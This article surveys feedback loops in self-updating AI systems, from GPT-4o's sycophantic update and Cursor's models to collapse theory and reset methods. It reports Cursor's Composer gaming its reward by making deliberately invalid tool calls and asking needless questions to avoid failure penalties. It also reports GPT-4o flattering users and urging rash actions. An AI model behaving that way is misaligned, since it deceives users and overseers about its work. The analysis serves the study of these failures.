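Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces a similar process, also called dreaming, for companies that build agents. On a schedule, it reviews past sessions, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes and workflows that several agents have adopted, and rewrites the agents' memory. Developers can let the changes take effect automatically or review them first. Agreement among agents that run on the same model is weak evidence that a workflow is right, for the same reason that a majority vote among one model's answers can be wrong. Anthropic reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests by Harvey, a customer that uses the agents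 for legal work, but doesn't give the rates.

| What changes | How often | What it learns from | Check on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of GPT-4o | Five major updates in about a year | Example answers and several rewards, including user ratings | Offline tests, expert testers, trial with a few users |
| ChatGPT's memory of a user | Automatically, in the background | Past conversations | The user can correct a summary |
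| Memory in Claude Managed Agents | On a schedule | Past sessions and existing memory | Human review, if the developer chooses it |
| Weights of Cursor's suggestion model | Every 1.5 to 2 hours during training | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Not described |
| Weights of Cursor's coding agent | Up to once every five hours | Users' reactions to its work | Automatic tests |

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

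On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

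Small changes can combine in this way even if none is harmful alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward favors a frank answer over a flattering one by 0.20 points, user ratings favor the flattering answer by 0.15, and another change favors it by 0.10. The frank answer still scores higher if only one of the two is added, but with both, the flattering answer leads by 0.05 and training makes it more likely. OpenAI has not published the weights of its signals or an experiment that separates the changes, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed.

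OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, but none of its release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares the results, users seemed to like it. These tests partly measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal OpenAI had just added to training. A model trained to please raters should do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved. OpenAI gave the test more weight than its experts' doubts and launched the update.

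*The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that users soon complained. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday, April 27, that the behavior was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavior problems block a launch even when A/B test results look good.

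This was a batch update shaped partly by user ratings, not a model learning from its own labels, although the model's tone could influence those ratings. For the error to reinforce itself, OpenAI would have had to train a later model on ratings of the flattering one. It withdrew that version within days, so the episode is evidence of only the first step of a possible feedback loop.

### Cursor's models learn from programmers

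Cursor's suggestion model, called Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson and colleagues illustrate its training with a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore gains by making a suggestion only when p is above 25 percent. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion, among other things.

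The method needs data from the current version of the model, because the update formula assumes that the model being trained chose the recorded actions. Cursor therefore has to deploy a version, collect reactions to it and train again. Cursor reports that the resulting model makes 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that programmers accept them at a 28 percent higher rate. If usage stayed the same, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 percent (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the benefit came mainly from showing fewer unwanted ones.

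The model also learns less when it shows no suggestion, because users have nothing to accept or reject, just as police patrols record no crime in districts they don't visit. Random variation still produces an occasional suggestion, but a model that has become too cautious in some situation gets little data that could correct this.

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, carries out longer tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. In each cycle, the company turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates all the weights and runs a set of tests. It deploys the new version if the tests show no significant decline. Jackson and colleagues report these changes from A/B tests of Composer 1.5:

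| Measure | Change, by the company's own figures |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages from users | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The results include no sample sizes or margins of error. They suggest that frequent updates can help, but they don't show how the model would change over months without intervention.

Composer also learned two ways to exploit its reward. At first, the company discarded every example that contained an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed request to read a file, so the model began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1, and the chance of success is 30 percent. A real attempt then scores −0.4 on average, while an invalid call avoids any penalty. The company fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

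In the second exploit, the agent asked clarifying questions instead of writing code. The company based part of the reward on the agent's edits, so the agent could avoid a penalty for risky code by making no edits. Questions are useful when a request is unclear, but this reward never gave the agent a reason to stop asking and start editing. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until the company noticed the decline and changed the reward.

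In both exploits, a gap in the reward let the model avoid the penalty for a failed attempt. Neither required the model to treat its own answer as correct.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, where it only shows up as a higher score, because real users want their work done. This argument assumes that the reward captures what users want. The GPT-4o update did well with users in its trial but still served them badly. Code is easier to check than conversation because faulty code may fail to run, but a programmer can still keep a faulty edit without noticing the fault.

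### Goblins in the training data

Another case comes closer to the loop in which a model learns from its own output. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025.

The habit was most common in the "Nerdy" personality, one of several that users could choose. That personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI found that a reward meant to encourage this personality gave higher scores to answers with creature words in 76.2 percent of the data sets the company checked.

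According to OpenAI, the loop began with a reward that favored a playful style. Some of the rewarded answers contained creature words, and the model then used these words more often. Developers used some of its answers as examples in later training, which made the words even more likely. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the examples used to train GPT-5.5, along with an unusual number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

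OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with it. OpenAI then added an instruction to suppress the words in Codex, its coding product. Futurism's *Creature Feature* reports that OpenAI explained the habit publicly only after users and the press had noticed it.

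The evidence for the loop is incomplete. During training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions as in answers with them. The reward could therefore have spread the habit without any reuse of old answers. To measure the effect of reuse, OpenAI would need to train two copies of a model with the same rewards, one with the creature examples and one without. It has not reported such a comparison.

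### Why the field evidence is thin

The goblin habit is the only product failure described here in which developers are documented to have trained a model on its own earlier answers. None of the accounts describes prediction collapse or an error that kept growing over many releases. Laboratory studies compare an updating model with a frozen copy, but outsiders can't do this with a company's model, and companies choose which failures to publish. Field studies of recommenders have conflicting results, and most of the medical cases are hypothetical.

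The published cases may also overrepresent errors that are easy to notice. Mentions of goblins are easy to count, but a slight bias in advice about money or health could persist without users recognizing it. The small number of published cases is therefore weak evidence of how often such errors occur.

Batching slows the loop because a model can learn from its changed behavior only after another round of training. At one version every five hours, Composer goes through five rounds in 25 hours, while GPT-4o took about a year to go through five major updates. Large batches also average out odd reactions from individual users, but they don't remove preferences that many users share, such as wanting the model to agree with them.

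Tests before release give developers a chance to stop a bad update if the tests measure the right behavior. Rollback limits how long a bad version stays in use. Rollback worked within about a day for GPT-4o because the previous version was still available. It would not have removed the goblins from the examples for GPT-5.5, since restoring old weights doesn't change the data set.

Automatic memory updates have fewer of these safeguards, because a company can test the process that writes memories but can't test every user's memory before the next conversation. Anthropic's version makes updates easier to reverse. The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* reports that Dreaming leaves the original memory intact. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, a log records which session each memory came from, and developers can restore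 an earlier version, though someone first has to notice that a memory is wrong.

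## When does the loop end in collapse, and when in stable error?

Companies usually step in before a product's feedback loop reaches its end, so the best evidence on how these loops end comes from theory and laboratory experiments. That evidence suggests three dynamics. This grouping combines results from separate fields and does not appear in any of the studies themselves.

In sampling loss, each round trains on a limited sample of the previous round's output, so rare cases disappear by chance. Reinforcement increases the lead of whichever option is already ahead. In displacement, the loop returns to the same state after every small disturbance, but a constant bias keeps that state away from the truth.

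| Dynamic | Where it occurs | Effect of the starting point | Ending without correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling loss | Generative models retrained only on generated data | Sets the odds: an outcome that starts at 51 percent survives in 51 percent of runs | One outcome, picked by chance |
| Reinforcement | Classifiers that lower their entropy; language models rewarded for confidence or majority answers | Usually decides the winner | Near certainty in one answer per question, or one answer to every question |
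| Displacement | Watch-time predictors; diffusion models that leave a little noise in each image | None, once the loop has settled | A steady state away from the truth |

Running several copies of a system can help tell these dynamics apart. Under displacement, copies with different starting points end up in the same place, but under reinforcement each keeps its own leading answer. Under sampling loss, even identical copies drift apart. Larger samples slow sampling loss, as in the refitted bell curves, but they don't remove a constant bias. They also help a leading answer win, because other answers are less likely to overtake it by chance.

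Many loops combine these dynamics. In majority-vote training, chance in the early votes can overturn a narrow lead, and a low temperature adds reinforcement to a generative model's loss from sampling. Agent memory is the hardest to classify, because the clearest example, the customer-service agent that learned to grant refunds, comes from a single simulated run.

### How much exploration stops a leader

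Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how strong exploration must be to stop reinforcement. Exploration is their name for anything in the training objective that keeps answers spread out. They consider a model that trains on one question with n possible answers. The reward for each answer is the probability that another sampled answer agrees with it. Exploration comes from a smoothing term of strength c, which pulls every answer's probability toward 1/n.

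Suppose one answer leads with probability M and its rivals are equally probable. The reward widens the lead and the smoothing narrows it. Both effects are proportional to the size of the lead, so the lead cancels out of the comparison. The leader grows if

c < n/(n − 1) · M(1 − M)

and shrinks if c is larger. The right-hand side is greatest when M is one half. A leader with a low probability gets little more agreement than its rivals, and one close to 100 percent has almost nothing left to gain. For ten answers, the smoothing needed to stop the leader's growth is:

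| Leader's probability | Just above 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing needed | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The outcome therefore depends on which of three ranges c falls in:

- Below 1/n, or 0.10 for ten answers, one answer always takes over. At c = 0.05, it ends with about 95 percent. Hwang and Hwang prove that, from almost any start, the winner is the answer that was most probable at the beginning, whether or not it is correct.
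- Above n/(4(n − 1)), or 0.278, every start leads to ten equally likely answers, so the model is guessing.
- Between these values, both endings are stable and the start decides. At c = 0.2, a leader that starts below 23.5 percent falls back to 10 percent, while one that starts above it rises to 76.5 percent, provided that its rivals are equally probable.

With 100 possible answers, the two boundaries are 0.01 and 0.253, so the range in which the outcome depends on the starting point is wider. With two answers, both boundaries are 0.5, so there is no such range.

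Smoothing can be much weaker if it begins early. At c = 0.2, it holds back a leading answer at 20 percent but can't displace one at 50 percent. In this model, changing the learning rate or the sampling temperature affects how fast an answer takes over but not whether it does.

These results describe average updates, ignoring chance variation in individual votes, and use a simpler reward than a majority vote. For majority votes among 16 samples and ten possible answers, Hwang and Hwang compute higher boundaries of 0.363 and 0.766, again with equal rivals. The usual penalty in test-time reinforcement learning for moving away from the original model has a weight of only 0.001. It pulls toward the original model's probabilities instead of equal ones, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that the penalty is far too weak to prevent lock-in.

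### The same settings with two endings

Hwang and Hwang tested the boundaries on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which answered each of 64 ten-option questions with a single letter. They used the agreement reward with groups of 16 samples, which lowers the predicted boundaries slightly, to 0.0875 and 0.243.

Four runs started with a model that had already settled on one letter per question and slowly raised the smoothing. The model stopped favoring those letters at 0.240 to 0.243, almost exactly as predicted. Runs in the opposite direction started with a model whose answers were evenly spread and slowly lowered the smoothing. One letter became dominant at 0.103 to 0.119, somewhat above the predicted 0.0875. Random variation in the samples probably caused the early shift, since a small lead is enough near the boundary.

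With smoothing fixed at 0.18 and a low learning rate, both endings persisted in all three pairs of runs. Models that started with evenly spread answers kept them that way, while those that started with one letter per question still gave their leading letters an average probability of 68 to 77 percent after 300 steps.

The theory covers one question at a time, but the 64 questions shared the same adjustable weights. In ten runs at fixed smoothing, the answers started out evenly spread and then one took the lead. In nine of those runs, the model ended up favoring the same letter on every question, and in the tenth it favored the same letter on 92 percent of them. The lock-in that the theory describes for a single question was therefore prediction collapse in the actual model.

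### Why exploration can't correct a wrong majority

Smoothing and the reward for agreement both treat all answers alike. For a correct answer to overtake a more probable wrong one, the two would first have to become equally probable. The training rule would then move both by the same amount, so they would stay equal. Hwang and Hwang use this argument to prove that symmetric exploration never changes the order of the answers. It can keep the correct answer among the samples, but it can't move it ahead of a wrong answer that started out more probable.

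The proof again leaves out luck and shared weights, both of which can change the order. In the letter experiment, the leading letter did change on some questions. But the exploration term doesn't make such a change more likely to favor the correct answer. That requires a signal that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, such as a check of the solution.

To measure the benefits and drawbacks of exploration in written mathematics, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on majority votes for 200 steps, using 128 problems from MATH-500 and eight solutions per problem. They used labels to choose the problems so that the initial majority answer was wrong on half of them.

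A bonus for rare answers was used instead of smoothing. It equaled a coefficient times −ln(the answer's share of the group). Suppose seven of the eight solutions agree and one differs. The majority answer gets 1 point more from the vote, and the rare answer gets ln 7 (about 1.95) times the coefficient more from the bonus. The rare answer therefore scores higher overall when the coefficient is above about 0.51.

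With a bonus coefficient of 0.6, at most 2 percent of the initially undecided problems ended with the same answer in at least 95 percent of samples, compared with 66 to 79 percent without the bonus. These figures exclude problems for which many solutions no longer contained a final answer, and such problems became more common in some runs.

The same coefficient failed when the researchers added the bonus after GRPO had divided the vote rewards by their standard deviation. In a group split seven to one, that division raises the vote's advantage from 1 point to roughly 3, so a bonus of 0.6 × 1.95 = 1.17 points is too small to offset it. Between 62 and 77 percent of the problems locked in, about as many as with no bonus.

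With the bonus, at least one of 32 attempts was right on 71.0 percent of the problems, compared with 56.1 percent without it. But single-attempt accuracy was 36.5 percent with the bonus and 48.1 percent without it. The model had scored 35.4 percent before training, so the bonus eliminated nearly all the improvement in single-attempt accuracy.

A wider choice of answers is useful only if something can pick the right one. When a separate model that grades reasoning steps chose among 32 attempts, accuracy was 56.9 percent after training with the bonus and 52.6 percent after training without it. The untrained model reached 60.3 percent with the same grader, so neither kind of training helped when the grader was available. These results come from one small model on a deliberately difficult set of problems, and training could do better on problems where the majority answer is correct more often.

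### Separate errors or one shared answer

Wrong answers locked in question by question are stable errors, but in prediction collapse the answers move together. In the simulations by Ding, this happens above a critical number of training questions, which is approximately

N = 2.6 / (λ² · ln(F*/F)).

Here λ measures how strongly a shared parameter moves every answer. F measures how strongly a question reinforces its initial favorite, and F* is the maximum value of F. The figure 2.6 comes from the simulations. Doubling λ cuts the critical number of questions to about a quarter. With λ at 0.1 and favorites starting at 62 percent, the formula gives about 500 questions, close to the simulated threshold. If favorites start at 70 percent, it gives about 1,900, because more confident answers leave less time for a shared shift to grow.

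Close to the threshold, the same settings can lead to either collapse or stable error. In runs with 584 questions, some models collapsed and others didn't, depending only on random variation in the samples. The outcome was fixed within about the first 100 passes through the questions.

Ding also tried to prevent collapse by rewarding an even overall mix of the two possible answers. In the simplified model, accuracy held up. In a small transformer, the answers stayed balanced, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network was confidently sorting the questions in a way that had nothing to do with the task. The reward had replaced prediction collapse with a stable error that was just as inaccurate and harder to notice.

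### How a displaced class center can turn into collapse

Image classifiers can also go from a small displacement to full collapse. Hoang and colleagues analyze a classifier that sorts single numbers into two classes and stores a center and a spread for each class. After labeling new examples, it moves each center a small step toward the average of the examples it assigned to that class. It starts with the true values, and the researchers then make it label some examples of class 1 as class 0.

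Let ε be the share of examples labeled 0 that really belong to class 1. If these examples are typical of class 1, the average of everything labeled 0 is

(1 − ε) · μ₀ + ε · μ₁,

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the true centers. If ε stays constant, the stored center of class 0 moves to this value and stops. With true centers at 0 and 2 and an ε of 20 percent, it stops at 0.4. The paper doesn't state this result separately, but it follows from the update formula in the proofs. A constant error rate below the level needed for collapse therefore produces only a stable error.

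Hoang and colleagues prove that the classifier ends up labeling everything 0 if and only if the error rate ε rises to the true share of class 1, which is 50 percent when the classes are equally common. The center keeps moving toward μ₁ only while ε is larger than the fraction of the distance already covered. An error rate of 20 percent moves it a fifth of the way, and it can't go further unless the error rate increases.

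The error rate can increase without any new fault, because a displaced center also shifts the boundary between the classes. One simulation used bell curves centered at 0 and 2 and flipped a random 10 percent of the labels that correctly assigned an example to class 1. The classifier collapsed even though the flip rate stayed constant. An identical classifier without flipped labels remained accurate.

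A calculation shows how a constant flip rate can produce a rising ε. When the boundary is at 1.0, halfway between the centers, about 22 percent of the examples labeled 0 belong to class 1, counting both the flipped labels and the ordinary overlap between the curves. With the same flip rate, this rises to 29 percent if the boundary moves to 1.5 and to 36 percent if it moves to 2.0. Whether a constant fault stays harmless depends on how many more examples each shift of the boundary mislabels. Classes that are far apart have few examples near the boundary, so they should tolerate a larger fault.

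Experiments with real images are consistent with the two-class theory. After 20 passes through CIFAR-10-C, RoTTA labeled nearly every animal "deer" and most vehicles "airplane". Classes that had similar representations in the original model were more likely to merge. The theory is only a rough guide to such networks, though, because it assumes that mislabeled examples are typical of their class. Real mistakes are often borderline cases, which would move the center less.

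### What an operator would see

In majority-vote training, the reward rises toward its maximum whether the model collapses or settles into a stable error, so the reward can't be used to tell them apart. But a person who reads ten answers from a fully collapsed model will probably notice that they are all the same, while a model with a stable error still gives varied and plausible answers.

A steady score is weak evidence that a system is sound, even when the score is measured against correct labels. The table shows Hoang and colleagues' percent accuracy over repeated passes through CIFAR-10-C, with a few classes dominating each batch.

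| Method | Pass 1 | Pass 10 | Pass 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 56.5 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| PeTTA | 75.7 | 77.2 | 77.0 |
| TRIBE | 84.7 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| RoTTA | 75.4 | 45.9 | 29.7 |
| ROID | 27.3 | 27.2 | 27.3 |
| CoTTA | 17.8 | 11.1 | 10.7 |

ROID is as steady as PeTTA, but it settles 29 points below the unadapted model, while PeTTA settles about 20 points above it. We can't tell from these totals whether ROID still uses all ten classes or has partly collapsed. On ImageNet-C, ROID is just as steady but stays about 20 points above the unadapted model, so the same method can settle in a good or a bad state depending on the data.

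A plateau may also be temporary. TRIBE, another method for adapting during use, seemed to settle at 82 percent but showed signs of collapse in a longer run of 40 passes. On ImageNet-C, its accuracy fell from 36.4 percent on the first pass to 15.0 percent on the eleventh, then to 3.5 percent on the twelfth.

### What can undo each ending

Once labeling errors stop, the loop's own updates can move a displaced center back toward its correct position. In the two-class example, suppose the errors stop while the center of class 0 is at 0.4. With equally common classes and the step size from the simulation, each update removes 2.5 percent of the remaining displacement, so about half is left after 27 updates and 8 percent after 100.

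Collecting more of the same kind of data doesn't help if the data are biased, as with the video site's two equally good videos. A generative model also can't recover rare cases it has lost by training on its own output, though new human data can restore them.

Hoang and colleagues say a collapsed classifier cannot recover unless the operator restores its original weights. In their two-class model, a class's center moves only when the classifier assigns examples to that class. Once the classifier labels every example 0, the center of class 1 stops moving, no matter how many more examples arrive.

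Majority-vote training also stops once all the samples agree, but strong exploration can restart it. In another letter experiment, Hwang and Hwang started eight runs from a collapsed model, with an exploration bonus above the level predicted to release it. All eight left the collapsed state within 240 steps, while eight matching runs with a weaker bonus stayed collapsed.

But leaving the collapsed state doesn't restore what the model knew. Under strong smoothing, the models that left it gave all ten letters almost equal probability, so they had gone from repeating one letter to guessing. Hwang and Hwang say their results don't show how to repair a collapsed model. An operator who wants the old accuracy back still needs a saved copy of the weights or new training with correct answers.

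### Which ending does more harm

Prediction collapse causes more mistakes per day, but a stable error can cause more in total because it lasts longer. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day. If it collapses and gets 900 wrong a day for two days before the operator shuts it down, it makes 1,800 mistakes. A stable error that adds only 20 mistakes a day causes 7,300 in a year.

Collapse is also dangerous when no one reviews the output before it takes effect. A collapsed classifier that controls a machine can do serious damage in minutes, and a quick rollback won't undo the damage.

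Stable errors may fall mostly on one group while hardly changing the average error rate. In the two-class example, moving the estimated center of class 0 from 0 to 0.4 shifts the boundary from 1.0 to 1.2 if both classes keep the same spread. The classifier then misses 21 percent of class 1 instead of 16 percent, but mislabels 12 percent of class 0 instead of 16 percent. Its overall error rate rises only from 15.9 to 16.3 percent. If class 1 were patients with a disease, the number who go undiagnosed would rise by a third.

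## What keeps a self-updating system stable?

Loading a saved copy of the original weights repairs a collapsed classifier, and an operator can also do this routinely, before any visible failure. The original weights are the easiest reference outside the loop to use, because they require no labels or human attention. Checked labels, independent verifiers and human reviewers take more work, but they can supply information that the original model never had, as new human text does for generative models.

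### A full reset every 1,000 updates

Press and colleagues tested the simplest version, which they call RDumb. It uses ETA's update rule and restores all the original weights after every 1,000 updates. On CCC, its accuracy was 49.3 percent at the Easy level, 38.9 percent at Medium and 9.6 percent at Hard. It was more accurate than the unadapted model at every level, whereas ETA without resets was less accurate than the unadapted model at Medium and Hard. RDumb also beat the unadapted model on CCC-Medium with all nine networks they tested, by 3 to 22 points.

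RDumb resets the model every 1,000 updates, which limits how long an error can grow and splits a CCC run of 7.5 million images into about 117 short runs. RDumb therefore helps as long as the average short run helps, which is not always the case. Sójka and colleagues ran RDumb with only 10 images per batch on DomainNet-126, a set of pictures in several styles, and it scored 51.5 percent, against 54.7 percent for the unadapted model. Recomputing μ and σ without any learning scored 49.6 percent, so the loss probably came from poor estimates based on ten images, which resetting does not fix. With 64 images per batch, RDumb averaged 53.3 percent over their five long benchmarks, more than any other method they compared.

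### Resetting only the layers near the output

A full reset also discards useful learning. To measure this, Lim and colleagues cycled models 20 times through four kinds of image damage on which the unadapted model gets fewer than 10 percent of images right. The table shows ROID's accuracy, in percent, with and without resets.

| Method | First visit | Twentieth visit |
|---|---|---|
| ROID alone | 35.3 | 38.0 |
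| ROID with full resets every 1,000 updates | 35.6 | 35.8 |
| ROID with adaptive selective resets | 35.7 | 43.0 |

The adaptive selective reset is their own method. It acts when predictions crowd into unusually few classes, and it restores only a share of the layers, counted back from the output:

share = r₀ + λ · (current concentration − usual concentration)

Here r₀ is the smallest share of layers the method resets, and λ sets how quickly the share grows with the severity of the problem. With 15 layers and a share of 0.5, the eight layers nearest the output return to their original weights, and the other seven keep their updated weights. Lim and colleagues chose this order because earlier studies found that wrong labels corrupt the layers nearest the output first. A penalty then pulls the weights that mattered most for earlier images toward their average values from before the reset, which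 recovers some of what the reset erased.

Lim and colleagues report that using selective rather than full resets with ROID raised accuracy on CCC-Hard from 15.4 to 22.2 percent, a relative gain of 44 percent. Accuracy rose by 1.7 percentage points on CCC-Easy and 2.8 on CCC-Medium. With a vision transformer, accuracy on CCC-Hard rose from 25.7 to 28.1 percent. They tuned the method on a small part of one held-out CCC-Hard run, which may have favored it at that difficulty level.

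Both the timing of the resets and the choice of which layers to reset contributed to the method's score. In a single CCC-Hard run, the complete method scored 21.4 percent. It scored 17.2 percent with resets every 20,000 updates, and 16.0 percent with full resets at the adaptive times.

Himanshu Mishra's *RDumb++* keeps full resets but triggers them when the model's predictions change abruptly. On CCC-Medium, its two versions averaged 44.2 and 43.8 percent, compared with 41.6 percent for RDumb. The gain of the better version was 5.7 points when the damage to the images changed fastest and 0.5 points when it changed slowest, which fits the idea that a fixed schedule often resets at the wrong time. (The paper's text claims an average gain of 3 to 5 points, but its results table supports only 2 to 3.)

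Mishra also tried soft resets, which move every weight partway back toward its starting value. In the main comparison they averaged 41.7 percent, hardly better than RDumb. Moving every weight halfway back keeps half of every harmful change and discards half of every useful one. A selective reset removes all the changes in some layers and none in others, so it can do better if the harmful changes are concentrated near the output.

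### Penalties for leaving the original weights

A penalty on weight changes limits the model's drift at every update, instead of bringing the model back after it has drifted. EATA's penalty is heavier for changes to weights that matter more to the original model's predictions. In tests by Press and colleagues, it kept ResNet-50 more accurate than the unadapted model.

A small calculation shows why the right strength is hard to find. Let d be the distance from the original weights. Suppose the loop pushes outward with a force of g + k·d, where g is a constant bias and k measures how much each departure reinforces itself, while the penalty pulls back with a force of λ·d. The two balance at

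d = g / (λ − k), provided that λ is larger than k.

With g = 0.1 and k = 0.4, a penalty of 0.8 holds the model at a distance of 0.25. A penalty of 0.5 lets it reach 1, and with a penalty of 0.3 the model keeps moving away. The operator doesn't know k, which depends on the model and the images. A strong penalty also limits useful adaptation. A penalty that prevents collapse still leaves the constant bias in place, so the loop settles at a stable error.

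Real networks are less predictable than this. The vision transformer, for example, did worse when the penalty was doubled. The penalty also matters less once a model resets regularly. In Lim and colleagues' runs, adding it to a model that reset every 1,000 updates improved accuracy by about half a point on CCC-Easy and CCC-Medium and by 1.3 points on CCC-Hard.

### A teacher that never learns

In methods with a teacher and a student, the operator can freeze the teacher and update only the student's weights. The frozen teacher still makes mistakes, but they don't multiply, because the student's learning doesn't change the teacher. Sójka and colleagues ran their simplified test with a frozen teacher and with one that kept updating. They tried two training objectives, one that matches the teacher's predictions and a contrastive one that compares the two networks' internal representations of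 images. The table shows the student's accuracy in percent.

| Objective | Teacher | 20 passes through ImageNet-C | CCC-Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unadapted model) | – | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Matching predictions | Averaged | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Matching predictions | Frozen | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| Contrastive | Averaged | 22.1 | 5.8 |
| Contrastive | Frozen | 36.9 | 31.8 |

The student can become more accurate than its frozen teacher. The two networks receive different altered versions of each image, so the student has to learn features that don't depend on the alterations.

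The researchers also froze the teacher in four complete methods. The number of cases that ended at least 1 percent below the unadapted model fell from 21 of 40 to three, and all three used batches of 10 images. With a frozen teacher, the share of images that the original model had classified correctly but the student got wrong stayed level, whereas it usually rose with averaged teachers.

Freezing can also limit how much a model learns. On the repeated ImageNet-C stream, a frozen teacher lowered CoTTA's accuracy from 52.8 to 35.4 percent. Even with a frozen teacher, a high learning rate can leave a model less accurate than if it had not adapted. At ten times the default rate on repeated CIFAR-10-C, the frozen teacher raised CoTTA's accuracy from 10.3 to 51.9 percent, still below the unadapted model's 56.5 percent.

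### Reference models for language models

The usual penalty on language models takes the frozen original as its reference, so training maximizes

average reward − β · KL(model ‖ reference)

If the rewards stay fixed, the solution to this objective is a model that gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the reference model gives a wrong answer 60 percent of the time, and the majority vote gives that answer a reward of 1 and all others 0. The trained model then gives the wrong answer 80 percent of the time with β = 1 and 99.6 percent of the time with β = 0.2. To keep it below 90 percent, β must be above 0.56.

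The runs described earlier used far smaller weights, 0.001 and 0.005, though the comparison is rough because GRPO rescales rewards. A penalty strong enough to restrain wrong answers would also restrain right ones.

### Votes from another wording or a slower copy

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) changes where the majority vote comes from. In one version, a larger model rewords every question. The model being trained answers both wordings, and its majority answer to each wording serves as the label for the other. In another, a copy of the model, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the model's weights, answers each question. The model earns a reward for matching the copy's majority answer.

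The models were trained on the MATH problems and on DAPO-14k, an English version of the DAPO set. Training with rewards from ordinary majority voting, self-certainty or entropy collapsed on both sets. Training with voting across two wordings stayed stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO-14k. Training with voting by the slow copy stayed stable on both for about 300 steps of 128 questions each.

After training on DAPO-14k, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 91.9 percent on GSM8K with votes from the slow copy and 64.1 percent with ordinary votes. On the harder MATH500 test, it scored 77.8 percent with the slow copy's votes, 73.4 percent with ordinary votes, and 83.6 percent when trained on true answers.

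Much of the benefit of rewording may come from the extra questions. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B-Base on both wordings of the MATH problems with ordinary votes, so neither wording supplied labels for the other. On four math tests, this model scored within 1.5 points of the cross-labeled version, and it scored higher on one. In both designs, the votes come from the same model or a recent version of it, so a misconception that doesn't depend on the wording will appear in both sets of votes.

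Frozen copies did worse than slowly updated ones here, which seems to contradict the image results. With Qwen3-8B-Base on DAPO-14k, a frozen copy gave 88.4 percent on GSM8K, against 94.0 percent for a slowly updated copy. The length of the runs may explain why the results differ. Zhang and colleagues slow the averaging during the run by raising its factor from 0.99 to 0.9999, so after 300 steps about a fifth of the copy's weights still come from the original model. By then the copy has almost stopped changing, whereas CoTTA's teacher continues to change. An averaged copy that works for 300 steps may therefore fail in a system that never finishes training.

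### A few checked labels

The original weights contain no information about the correct answers for new images, but a person can supply those answers. *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Wang and Ding, 2025) describes a method that requests one label per batch. The method adds slight noise to the network's internal description of each image and picks the image whose prediction changes most. It favors classes it hasn't requested labels for recently.

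On one pass through ImageNet-C, the unadapted model reached 18.0 percent accuracy, and ETA, the best method without labels, reached 43.1 percent. Accuracy was 46.2 percent with one label per batch and 48.1 percent with three, so the first label added about 3 points over ETA and the next two together added about 2 more.

How the model uses the label matters as much as having it. A simpler method with one label per batch scored 39.4 percent, worse than ETA with no labels. The model often gets the labeled image wrong, so that image produces a much larger gradient than the confident predictions in the rest of the batch, and the model overfits to it. Wang and Ding weight the labeled and unlabeled gradients to make them equal in size. If their sizes are 9 and 1, the weights are 0.2 and 1.8, and each contributes 1.8 to the update.

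*WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) reduces labels to at most one for every two batches, or under 1 percent of images at its batch size of 64. It requests a label when the model is confident about an unusually large share of a batch, on the theory that the model can then absorb a correction reliably. It then picks the image in that batch on which the current model differs most from an averaged copy of itself. On ImageNet-K, a test with natural instead of artificial changes, the method reached 42.8 percent accuracy, compared with 42.0 percent for Wang and Ding's method with twice as many labels.

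This rule directs labels to predictions that are still changing. When the model has settled on a wrong prediction for an image, it differs little from its average, so the rule will seldom select that image for labeling. Using some of the labels on randomly chosen images would help find these mistakes.

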